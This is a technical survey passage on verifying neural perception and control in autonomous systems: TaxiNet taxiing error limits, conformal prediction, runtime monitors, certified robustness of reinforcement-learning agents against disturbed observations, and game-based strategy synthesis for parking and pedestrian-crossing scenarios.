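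Suppose engineers measure TaxiNet's error every 0.2 metres across the taxiway, and the error can change by at most 0.5 metres per metre of offset. Every position is within 0.1 metres of a sample, so the error there can exceed the error at that sample by at most 0.05 metres. The 0.5 limit is hard to justify, because the edge of a shadow or a skid mark may change the estimate abruptly, and measurements at the sampled positions cannot rule this out.

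Each additional condition also multiplies the number of images needed. A regular grid of ten thousand images would sample Katz and colleagues' range every 0.22 metres and 0.6 degrees. Adding ten levels each of sunlight, cloud and surface water would require ten million.

Conformal prediction, the ranking method that Hashemi and colleagues applied to segmentation networks, does not need smoothness. If every ordering of 99 recorded errors and one new error is equally likely, the new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

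A single limit for all positions can be needlessly loose. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) considers robots that follow one another by camera. Their errors grow when the leader is near the edge of the image, so the paper sorts the recorded errors into categories and calculates a limit for each. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses different limits for different regions of states. In a standard simulation of a car on a hill, this gave much smaller reachable sets than limits that depended only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. More regions require more data,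 since a 99% limit needs at least 99 recorded errors in every region.

The stated probability also assumes that conditions stay the same. If engineers record errors on dry days and the aircraft then taxis in rain, the 99% no longer applies. A new controller designed around the error limit can also invalidate the 99%, because the controller takes the aircraft to different positions.

In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) address this problem for errors in learned models of motion. They update the controller in stages, calculate how much each update can shift the system's path, and adjust the error limit accordingly. They believe these are the first guarantees for such controllers that remain valid after this kind of shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes in the surroundings that may make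 predictions of other agents' movements less accurate. Both papers use forms of conformal prediction that tolerate some shift, but neither is about perception.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) adapts safety predictors for image-controlled systems to new conditions without hand-labelled data. On three benchmarks, including one with a racing car, the adapted predictors remained accurate and had far fewer false positives. These experiments are useful evidence, but they don't guarantee the same results under the next change in conditions. A conformal limit could cover rain if someone knew how far rain shifts the distribution of TaxiNet's errors, but measuring that would require labelled images of wet taxiways.

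### Monitoring the estimates

The proof needs no advance limit on TaxiNet's errors if a monitor, a separate program, can stop the aircraft before a wrong estimate causes harm. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such a monitor from the safety requirements. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion but assume nothing about the camera or the network, so they allow any estimate to be wrong by any amount.

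The simplest model by Păsăreanu and colleagues divides the offset and the heading each into left, centre and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first confirm that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. They then use a program that works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption, the least restrictive requirement on the network that still guarantees safety.

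Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, pointing straight, and TaxiNet wrongly estimates that it is heading left. The controller steers right, which in this model puts the aircraft in the right-hand interval, heading right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and steering right again would exceed the permitted heading, so it has to steer left. Three of the nine estimates produce that command, and the monitor aborts if it receives any of the other six.

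Two of the three permitted estimates are wrong about the aircraft's position or heading but still lead to the correct command. The requirement is therefore easier to meet than perfect accuracy. The project's industrial partner uses such requirements to help specify what the network must do.

The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so in effect it calculates the position from a known start and the commands given since then. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of offset and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The proof holds for any lighting or weather that affects only the images, which is a major advantage over a generator. But it depends on the model of motion, so the monitor's record could be wrong if a gust of wind or a slippery surface moves the aircraft unexpectedly.

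The method also works with finer intervals. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

The proof establishes that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but not that it reaches the other end, because the monitor may often stop it. Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's measured error rates to estimate the probability that the monitor aborts, and found that it approaches 1 as the aircraft continues to taxi, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The probabilities they list for the simplest model imply about an 8% chance of an abort within the first two steps.

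### Error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues ask how likely the aircraft is to break a safety requirement. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
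| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in the model. For example, when the aircraft is actually heading right, the model produces the estimate "left" with a probability of 10.7%. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, these probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. PRISM, a program by Kwiatkowska and others, then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of TaxiNet does not affect this calculation, which took less than 0.1 seconds over 30 steps.

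The published model implies a chance of about 1% that an aircraft starting on the centre line turns beyond 35 degrees within its first two moves. That would be unacceptable in service, but it isn't a realistic estimate for Boeing's system. The model is crude, since a single steering command can move the aircraft a whole interval sideways, and Păsăreanu and colleagues had not yet validated the model in hardware simulations.

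They also tested a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed. Of those, 65.8% had the correct offset interval, compared with 62.4% of all images, and the share with the correct heading interval rose from 70% to 76%. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of ten, the probability of ten failures in a row under the model is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

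This tiny figure depends on treating each new image as an independent draw. If glare from a low sun makes the first image fail, the next nine will probably fail too. Wrong estimates can persist for the same reason, and several errors in a row in the same direction are more dangerous than occasional errors that cancel out. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the test images are independent and representative samples and the distribution of images does not change.

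They calculated confidence intervals to account for the uncertainty of a small sample of images, but could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. The intervals would not show whether all the images came from clear days.

### Evidence for approval

An aircraft with such a system would need approval from a regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2021, EASA published a concept paper with its first usable guidance for "level 1" machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person. Păsăreanu and colleagues cite this paper and suggest that failure probabilities like theirs could help fill a gap in the quantitative evaluation needed for future approvals.

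Formal proofs of robustness could support a different part of an application. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark from Collins Aerospace. Collins says that safety-critical functions need high-assurance verification methods to obtain approval, and that assessing a network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functionality. On this view, a robustness proof is one piece of evidence about a component, and the applicant still has to show that the whole system is safe.

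The benchmark's three networks estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One type of property limits how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, and a third requires it to stay within an expected range for given input ranges. Engineers can write down all three because the inputs are physical measurements.

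A similar requirement for TaxiNet could be that small pixel changes around a stored image never move the estimated offset by more than, say, half a metre. Proving this would rule out some erratic behaviour, but it would not provide the error limit needed for the taxiing proof, which must hold for every image the camera may record along the way.

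## Reinforcement-learning agents with disturbed observations

TaxiNet only estimates a position, and a separate controller steers. In reinforcement learning, one network can do both jobs. An agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the trained network turns each observation directly into an action. Such a network still maps inputs to outputs, so researchers could reuse the certificates developed for image classifiers. But those certificates cover one decision at a time, while the reward depends on a whole episode, which is one complete run of the task.

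### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A deep Q-network has one output for each action. The output Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, so later rewards count for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. If noise or an attacker has shifted the observation, that action may be a poor one in the true state.

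Lütjens, Everett and How proposed a defence called CARRL in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent assumes that the true state lies within ε of the observation. It uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each action's value over all states within that distance, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a robot observes a pedestrian slightly to the left of its path. Going straight has a value of 0.9 if the observation is exact, but only 0.2 if the pedestrian is a little further right. Turning has a value between 0.7 and 0.8 in every possible state. An ordinary agent goes straight, but CARRL turns because turning has the higher worst-case value.

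A classifier's certificate would only show that the decision is sensitive to small changes, which does not help a robot that has to act anyway. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) also derives a limit on how much worse the cautious choice can be than the best action in the true state. The difference in value is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. For the robot, this is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

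The limit holds only if the network's values are correct. If they may be wrong by up to 0.1, the limit doubles to 0.4. The values are also correct only if the agent acts well afterwards, which it may not do if later observations are disturbed too. If each decision may lose 0.02 of reward, fifty decisions may then lose a whole point.

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that moved at 1 metre per second and could turn up to 30 degrees either way. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for colliding with another moving agent, and 0 otherwise. Its network had two layers of 64 neurons. The attacker shifted the other agent's observed position by up to 0.23 metres, and the researchers averaged each result over 500 runs.

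A larger ε led to fewer collisions under attack. The reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres but fell steeply beyond about 0.2 metres, because the robot kept away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think this is probably because a large ε includes states that were rare in training, where the network's values are unreliable. They add that even with perfect values, the robot might stop or move away if every action could lead to a collision in some possible state.

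In a pole-balancing task, an attack reduced the average time the pole stayed up from the maximum of 200 steps to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. For the video game Pong, Everett and colleagues let the attacker move the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL could then try every possible ball position in at most eight runs of the network, so it didn't need bounds. This works because the attack varies only in how far it moves the ball, and it would not protect the agent against arbitrary pixel changes.

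### A decision process with an attacker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the problem in a general form. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the discount γ, and the probabilities p of moving from one state to another. Their state-adversarial version adds a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. One step then works as follows:

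the attacker shows ν(s) from B(s); the agent draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)); the next state comes from p(· | s, a).

The last expression contains the true state s, so the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the state itself. "Robust reinforcement learning" can also mean resistance to changes in p, such as different friction, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two.

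A toy example with three states and two actions shows how much reward an agent can lose when an attacker falsifies its observations. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct action in the first state is the wrong one in the other two. An attacker can therefore reduce this agent's total to 0 by showing it the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the others. An agent that ignores its observations and chooses either action with equal probability collects 50 on average, with or without the attacker.

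In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the agent's observations are disturbed, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state reduces its reward in another.

They also prove a limit on the damage. If r is the largest possible reward in one step, and D is the largest change that the attacker can cause in the agent's action probabilities (measured by total variation distance), then the agent loses at most

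2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · r · D.

For γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. An agent in the toy example can't lose more than 100, so the formula gives a tighter limit only if D is below about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues use the formula mainly to guide training, penalising the network whenever a permitted change to the observation could alter its preferred action.

Their experiments on Atari games allowed changes of 1/255 to every pixel. With these changes, an ordinary agent went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point, and its score in Freeway fell from 34 to 0. The table gives results for agents trained with the penalty.

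| Game | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Share of actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

### From certified actions to certified reward

In Pong, the certified actions also guarantee the score. If no permitted change can alter the first action, the game reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The second action is also certified, so the third state is the same too, and so on to the end of the game.

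The argument fails at the first action without a certificate, because the game may then follow a path that nobody has checked. If 16 of 1,000 actions lack a certificate and each could go two ways, there are 65,536 possible paths, and the new paths may contain further uncertified actions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified reward was impossible for most tasks. More than half of their RoadRunner agent's actions had no certificate, yet it lost no reward under the attacks they tried. A stronger attack might have reduced the reward, but changing an action does not necessarily do so.

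*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies actions and total reward separately. For a single action, it averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation and applies the radius formula from randomized smoothing, using Q-values rescaled to between 0 and 1 in place of vote shares. If the best two actions have rescaled values of 0.6 and 0.5, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is only 0.06. Two values can be this close because the agent can make up for a poor move at the next step, in which case the small radius matters little.

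One of Wu and colleagues' methods computes a lower bound on the total reward by searching a tree. At each state it finds every action that an attack of size ε could make the agent take, follows them all, and takes the lowest total reward of any path. This requires a deterministic environment, and the tree can grow very quickly. For some agents the bound equalled the reward under an actual attack, so no higher bound was possible. Their certificates were much stronger for Freeway than for Pong, where the tree search gave useful bounds only against small attacks.

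Their other approach treats all the observations in an episode as one long input and adds noise to every part of it. If an attacker changes each of H observations by an L2 distance of ε, the long input changes by ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least as high as a certain lower percentile of the reward with noise alone:

percentile = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer, even if ε is only a tenth of σ:

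| Decisions in the episode | Percentile that bounds the median reward |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9 |
| 400 | 2.3 |
| 900 | 0.13 |
| 1,800 | 0.001 |

In the last row, only about one noisy episode in 90,000 falls below the bound, so estimating that frequency would take a very large number of runs.

### An attacker who adapts

The proof by Wu and colleagues for this second approach treats the attacker's changes as a fixed sequence, but a real attacker can watch the game and react. In Pong, for example, an attacker could wait until the noise happens to leave the paddle in a bad position, and only then hide the ball. The change at one step then depends on the noise at earlier steps. The smoothing theorem compares a distribution of noisy inputs with a shifted distribution of the same shape, but the attacked episodes no longer have such a distribution.

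Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap. Their attacker has one budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and may spend it at any time in response to everything that has happened so far. They prove that their guarantee for such an attacker need be no weaker than for one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If an episode with noise succeeds with probability p, it therefore succeeds under attack with a probability of at least

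Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.99, the bound is 91% if B equals σ and 63% if B is twice σ. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy for which the bound is exact, so no tighter bound can be derived from p alone.

At each step the agent adds noise to its observation once and runs its network once, so it acts without waiting for a vote. The many runs needed to estimate p take place beforehand. In Pong and pole balancing, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents achieved under attack. The undefended agents' reward is a low standard, though, given how badly the ordinary Pong agent of Zhang and colleagues did.

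"Success" can be any yes-or-no property of an episode. The choice matters for a robot among pedestrians because, with the rewards used to test CARRL, a guaranteed average reward of 0.9 would still allow collisions in up to 8% of runs. If the aim is to limit collisions, success should be defined as an episode without any. This would give an agent-level guarantee, but only for the simulated street and for small changes to the observations.

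If B equals σ and the attacker spreads it evenly over 1,800 camera frames, each frame may change by an L2 distance of only σ/42. For σ = 0.5, that is 0.012, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by three grey levels.

### 1,800 decisions a minute

An agent that makes 30 decisions a second makes 1,800 in a minute. If each is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the probability that all 1,800 are safe is 0.999^1800, or about 0.17.

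Independence is as doubtful here as it was for TaxiNet's images. A probability of 0.999 per decision is compatible with a 0.999 probability that the whole minute is safe, if all the failures occur together, but also with an agent that fails at least once in every minute, if they never do.

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities, so it does not require failures to be independent. At 30 decisions a second, an agent makes 1,800 decisions a minute. To keep the total failure probability for that minute below 0.1%, the bound allows each decision a failure probability of at most 0.001/1,800, or about 5.6 in ten million. Confirming this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 5.4 million independent decisions without a failure. That is 50 hours of driving, and much more in practice, since neighbouring frames are not independent.

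Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation of the sensor's error, which covers about 95% of readings. For a single quantity measured 1,800 times a minute, about 90 readings a minute would still fall outside that range.

These failure rates are less useful when there is an attacker, because they are averages over the situations in which they were measured. Suppose a policy is vulnerable in one frame out of 1,800. Random noise will rarely be large enough in that frame to cause a failure, but an attacker who watches the agent can wait for it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of attacking a Pong agent only when the ball is near its paddle. An attacker can also use small, harmless-looking changes to steer the agent into situations where it is weak.

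Feedback can let an agent correct its errors. If the robot in the CARRL experiments made ten decisions a second, one wrong turn of 30 degrees would put it about 5 centimetres off course, and the next decision could turn it back. Counting every wrong decision as a failure therefore overstates the risk. If harm requires two wrong decisions in a row, each with an independent probability of 0.001, the risk over a minute is less than 0.2%.

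This estimate again assumes that errors are independent. If the first error makes the second almost certain, two in a row are almost as likely as one. Some errors also leave no time for correction, such as a turn towards a pedestrian half a metre away. A proof that relies on recovery needs a model of how far each error moves the agent and which states it can return from, as in the taxiing example, where errors within a stated limit kept the aircraft inside a strip.

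### The brake light in a closed loop

A network's own actions can also turn occasional errors into permanent ones. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, a network learns to brake whenever the dashboard's brake light is on. Suppose the light in each frame shows whether the car was braking one frame earlier. If a human driver brakes 60 times in an hour-long recording, the network is wrong only in the 120 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, and right in 99.9% of the 108,000 frames. But when the network drives the car, the light shows whether the network itself was braking one frame earlier, so if it starts out not braking, it never brakes.

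On the road, the network's own braking controls the light. If the car isn't braking, the light stays off, so the network doesn't brake in the next frame or any later one, even when a pedestrian steps out. If something did make it brake once, the light would come on and the car would never start moving again. In the recording, each error lasted only one frame because the human driver's next action ended it, but on the road the error continues indefinitely.

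Certificates for single actions would not reveal the problem, even if every frame of the drive had one. They would only prove that the car hits the pedestrian with or without an attack. Policy smoothing could reveal it, because it estimates p from complete episodes in which the network acts, and this network would fail as soon as it had to brake. However, the simulator would have to turn on the dashboard light in response to the network's own braking. If it replayed the light from the human driver's recording instead, the network would brake almost perfectly and receive a high p.

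## Games and planning with neural perception: parking and a pedestrian crossing

In policy smoothing, engineers run a simulator of the street many times. Kwiatkowska's FUN2MODEL project, which aimed to move from function-based to model-based guarantees, instead models the network, the street and the other road user as one game. An algorithm then computes how well the agent can do against the best possible opponent.

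Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, define such a game. It has two agents and an environment. Each agent has a local state from a finite list, such as its speed, while the environment's state consists of real numbers, such as positions. A network turns the environment's state into a percept, which also comes from a finite list. One step goes as follows:

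1. Both agents choose an action at the same moment.
2. Each agent's local state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its old local state, its percept and both actions.
3. The environment moves to a new state, which depends on its old state and both actions.
4. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the new state.

One agent's gain is the other's loss, and a factor γ discounts later rewards, as in reinforcement learning. The value of the game is the highest expected total that the first agent can secure against the best opponent. The team has modelled two traffic situations in this way:

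| Part of the game | Parking | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | red car | car |
| Opponent | blue car | pedestrian |
| First agent's local state | which of two parking spots it is heading for | its speed, one of 11 values from 0 to 30 km/h |
| Environment state | positions of both cars (4 numbers) | pedestrian's position relative to the car, now and one step earlier (4 numbers) |
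| Percept | a cell of a 4-by-4 grid for each car | unlikely, likely or very likely to cross |
| First agent's actions | up, down, left, right, park | brake, keep speed, accelerate |

### Regions with the same percept

A computer cannot store a separate value for each of infinitely many positions, but a network returns the same percept throughout regions of them. The set of inputs that leads to a given percept is called its pre-image. For a ReLU network, the regions have flat sides, so a program can describe each one exactly with linear inequalities.

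In a simple parking example, a car on a line from 0 to 4 can stay put or move by 0.5 per step, and earns 1 for every step in which its network places it in the right-hand cell. That cell should begin at 2, but the trained network puts the boundary at 2.1. Value iteration starts with the two regions on either side of 2.1. It splits the left region at 1.6, because a car between 1.6 and 2.1 can reach the right-hand cell in one step and a car further left cannot. It then makes further splits at 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, after which the regions stop changing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, the value is 2.5 in the right-hand cell, 1.5 in the strip next to it and 0.9 in the one after that. The calculation uses the network's actual boundary, including its 0.1 error, which a grid drawn in advance would probably miss.

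With an opponent, each round solves a small game in every region:

new value of s = max over u₁, min over u₂, of the average of [reward + γ · old value of the next state],

where u₁ and u₂ are the probabilities with which the two agents choose their actions. The agents may need to randomise because they move at the same time, and a car that always headed for the same spot would be easy to block.

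In the parking game, each move covers 0.5 units in a 4-by-4 square. The red car earns 1,000 for each step at its chosen spot, or 500 if the blue car is there too, and loses 1,000 for a crash elsewhere. If both cars are heading for that spot and the blue car seems closer, the red car switches to the other spot with probability one half.

Yan and colleagues trained a perception network for this game with one hidden layer of ten neurons, but the run they timed used a simpler model whose cell boundaries are grid lines. That run took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. By the end, each car's square had split into 8 by 8 parts, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for each of the red car's two possible targets. Moves of half a unit line up exactly with grid lines one unit apart, but the network's boundaries are slanted, so they would probably produce many more regions.

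The run stopped when two successive rounds differed by less than a millionth, and Yan and colleagues point out that this rule does not guarantee an equally small error. Here, though, the error is below a millionth after 46 rounds, ignoring rounding error, because no value can exceed 2,500 in size and each round shrinks the remaining error to at most 60% of its previous size.

This accuracy applies to expected reward, which is a poor substitute for "never collide". With γ = 0.6, the penalty for a crash ten steps from now shrinks from 1,000 to about 6. In one part of the square, the computed strategy steers the red car away from its target just to delay an unavoidable crash.

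The rewards also depend on percepts. The model registers a crash when the network places both cars in the same cell, so a badly trained network would change what counts as a crash. Two cars could also touch across a cell boundary without a penalty.

Finally, Yan and colleagues assume full observability, so a strategy may use the exact positions of both cars. The network affects the rewards, the red car's switches between spots, and when a car may park, but its errors cannot give the strategy a wrong position for the blue car.

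### Deciding from percepts

In reality, the car has to act on its percepts. Many positions lead to the same percept, so the strategy must work with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be one metre or three metres from the kerb. She steps towards the road with probability 0.8 from the nearer position and 0.2 from the farther one. If the next percept shows that she did, the probability that she started from the nearer position rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

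This calculation requires the pedestrian's strategy, which may depend on her beliefs about the car, which may depend on the car's beliefs about her, and so on. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) avoid this regress in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* by making the game one-sided. The opponent sees the full state and can work out the first agent's belief, so neither side has to estimate the other's beliefs.

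Even with a single agent, some central problems of planning under partial observation are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The team's method, heuristic search value iteration, therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and narrows the gap between them. It repeatedly picks a belief where the gap matters most and improves both bounds there. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The proof assumes that the game has a value, but games with infinitely many states may not have one.

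The team tested the method on a pursuit game in a 3-by-3 square. The pursuer's network has one hidden layer of 14 neurons and maps the pursuer's own position to one of nine cells. The pursuer receives no information about the evader's position. With a reward of 100 for each capture and γ = 0.7, the method bounded the game's value between 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes, and between 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours.

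Yan and colleagues also trained a less accurate network, which sometimes reports the wrong cell. The pursuer then avoids moves that are actually safe, and the evader hides in places the pursuer never visits. With γ = 0.99, a pursuer that made a capture at every step would collect 10,000. With this network, the proven upper bound on what the pursuer can guarantee itself is 36, less than the reward for one immediate capture. This loss could not have been predicted from the network's error rate alone, because it depends on which errors an opponent can exploit.

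### The pedestrian crossing

The crossing game comes from the same 2023 paper. At each step, which lasts about 0.3 seconds, the car can brake or accelerate at 3 m/s², or keep its speed. The pedestrian can run towards the car's path or away from it at 4.5 m/s. The car receives a penalty of 200 for a crash, and there are no other rewards or penalties. Yan and colleagues trained the car's network on PIE, a public video dataset for predicting whether pedestrians intend to cross.

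The pedestrian has full information, including the car's speed and percept, and tries to cause a crash. People rarely behave like this, but a strategy that is safe against her is also safe against any other pedestrian whose movements the model allows. Uber's software in Tempe relied on a path that fitted the label. In this game, the pedestrian can cross even when the percept is "unlikely to cross", so the calculation includes the consequences of a wrong label.

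However, the worst case covers only the movements in the model, where the pedestrian cannot stand still or walk slowly. Each of her steps is at least 1.25 metres long, but the area that counts as a crash is only half a metre wide. From 0.9 metres to the side, she would step right across it, and it is unclear from the published equations whether that step counts as a crash.

Each run lasted two hours:

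| Possible starting positions | γ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest expected crash cost still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 140.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 805.92 | 1,000 | 194.1 |

The bounds are positive, although rewards of −200 and 0 cannot add up to a positive total. They would make sense if the program added 200 to the reward at every step, which would not affect any decision. If so, the upper bound is the total for a drive without a crash. The upper bound did not change in two hours. The last column is the difference between the two bounds.

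These guarantees are weak. At γ = 0.7, a crash that is certain to happen five steps from now carries a discounted penalty of 200 × 0.7⁵, or about 34, so even the best result in the table does not rule it out. The other two results do not rule out a certain crash at the next step. The runs also begin with the pedestrian either in one known position or in one of two possible positions, whereas a guarantee for a real crossing would have to cover a range of starts.

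The strategies did better in simulation than the bounds imply. Yan and colleagues report finding safe strategies in many cases. In one simulation they show, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, and they could not find a strategy that was always safe.

The car's brakes may matter as much as its neural network. The model covers pedestrians up to 10 metres ahead, and the crash area reaches 2.5 metres ahead of the car, which leaves 7.5 metres for stopping. Braking at 3 m/s², a car going faster than about 24 km/h cannot stop in that distance, even with perfect perception. Uber's car was allowed to brake more than twice as hard. The game gives no reward for getting past the crossing, so a car that stopped early and never moved again would earn the best possible score.

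A strategy used in real time must also be quick to compute. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2024), by the same team, addresses this for one-sided games. According to Kwiatkowska's summary, the method computes the lower bound in advance and then solves one linear program at each step, so it does not need to store a complete strategy.

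### Coordinates instead of pixels

Both traffic games use networks that take coordinates as input. The crossing network was trained on video data, but its input is the corner of a box around the pedestrian at two successive steps. A separate detector has to find the pedestrian in the camera image and draw the box. The game assumes that this box is exact, so the guarantee does not cover a detector that misses the pedestrian or puts the box in the wrong place.

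The games therefore specify two terms in the formula for "never collide", g (the movement of the world) and bₜ (the actions of others), but leave out the camera function h. They cover an important part of the failure in Tempe, where the car located the woman but did not classify her or predict her path correctly.

Replacing the coordinates with pixels would make the regions much harder to compute. Each neuron in a network's first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 14 lines can divide a plane into at most 106 pieces. With four inputs, 14 neurons can produce up to 1,471 pieces, and with 14 or more inputs, up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. An image has thousands of inputs, so a first layer of 300 neurons could produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces, compared with 45,151 for two inputs. The algorithm would then have to split these pieces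 further in every round.

Besides low dimension, the method requires that the designers know the rules of movement and the rewards, and that these have a form that keeps the regions simple. In both traffic games every action shifts a position by a known amount, so a region with flat sides still has flat sides after the shift, but a skidding car would be harder to model.

### Approximate pre-images

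One way to handle larger networks is to compute only part of a pre-image, the set of inputs that produce a required output. PREMAP, a method Kwiatkowska presented in a talk in May 2025, uses linear bounds, as ordinary verifiers do, to find input regions that are certain to produce that output.

For example, the toy network that illustrated branch and bound has two inputs between −1 and 1, and linear relaxation proves that its output y is at most x₁ + 2. If y must be at most 1.5, this bound guarantees the requirement wherever x₁ ≤ −0.5, which is 25% of the input square. Splitting both neurons into cases makes the network linear on each piece of the square, and combining the results shows that the requirement holds on 86% of the square. An ordinary verifier would only report that the requirement fails somewhere.

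PREMAP also splits regions, starting with those expected to give the largest gain in volume, and it can stop at any time with a valid partial answer. It can also compute regions guaranteed to contain the whole pre-image. Kwiatkowska describes it as the first method of this kind to scale to noise in every pixel of an image and to patch attacks that cover part of an image. The evaluation used MNIST handwritten digits and measured how much of a perturbation set the network still classifies correctly when a full proof fails.

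The team has also applied PREMAP to reinforcement-learning controllers to find states from which a controller is certain to reach a given set, and often only a few regions were needed to describe them. This brings PREMAP closer to the games, but value iteration requires the percept at every state, and a partial pre-image leaves some states undecided.

### A learned model of movement

The games require a model of how the environment moves, specified in advance. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, learn such a model from data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, rather than the single fixed set of weights in an ordinary network. The posterior is wide where the data leave the movement uncertain.

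The property is reach-avoid, meaning the agent must enter a goal region within N steps without touching anything unsafe. Wicker and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that the agent does this, working backwards from the goal. At the last step, the bound is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step, they divide the state space into small cells and use bound propagation to find sets of weights that take every state in a cell to places with a high bound. If weights with a total probability of 95% lead from a cell only to places with a bound of at least 0.9, the cell's own bound is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.82. The factor 0.96 is 0.99⁴, because the calculation covers only 99% of the random noise in each of four dimensions.

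That factor applies again at every step. By this formula, a state 18 or more steps from the goal cannot have a bound above one half, even if the learned model has no other uncertainty.

The main test is a simulated puck that must get past obstacles to a goal. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Wicker and colleagues compared a policy from reinforcement learning with one that they computed to make the bound as high as possible:

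| Obstacle layout | Average bound, learned policy | Average bound, computed policy | States with a bound above zero, learned policy | States with a bound above zero, computed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.21 | 0.79 | 64% | 81% |
| Three obstacles | 0.19 | 0.60 | 48% | 62% |
| Zigzag | 0.19 | 0.71 | 19% | 91% |

The computed policies also succeeded in 94% to 100% of simulated runs, compared with 79% to 82% for the learned ones. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and computing a policy took eight hours. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wicker and colleagues obtained bounds of about 0.5 with 48 state dimensions, but only for a property that extends one step ahead.

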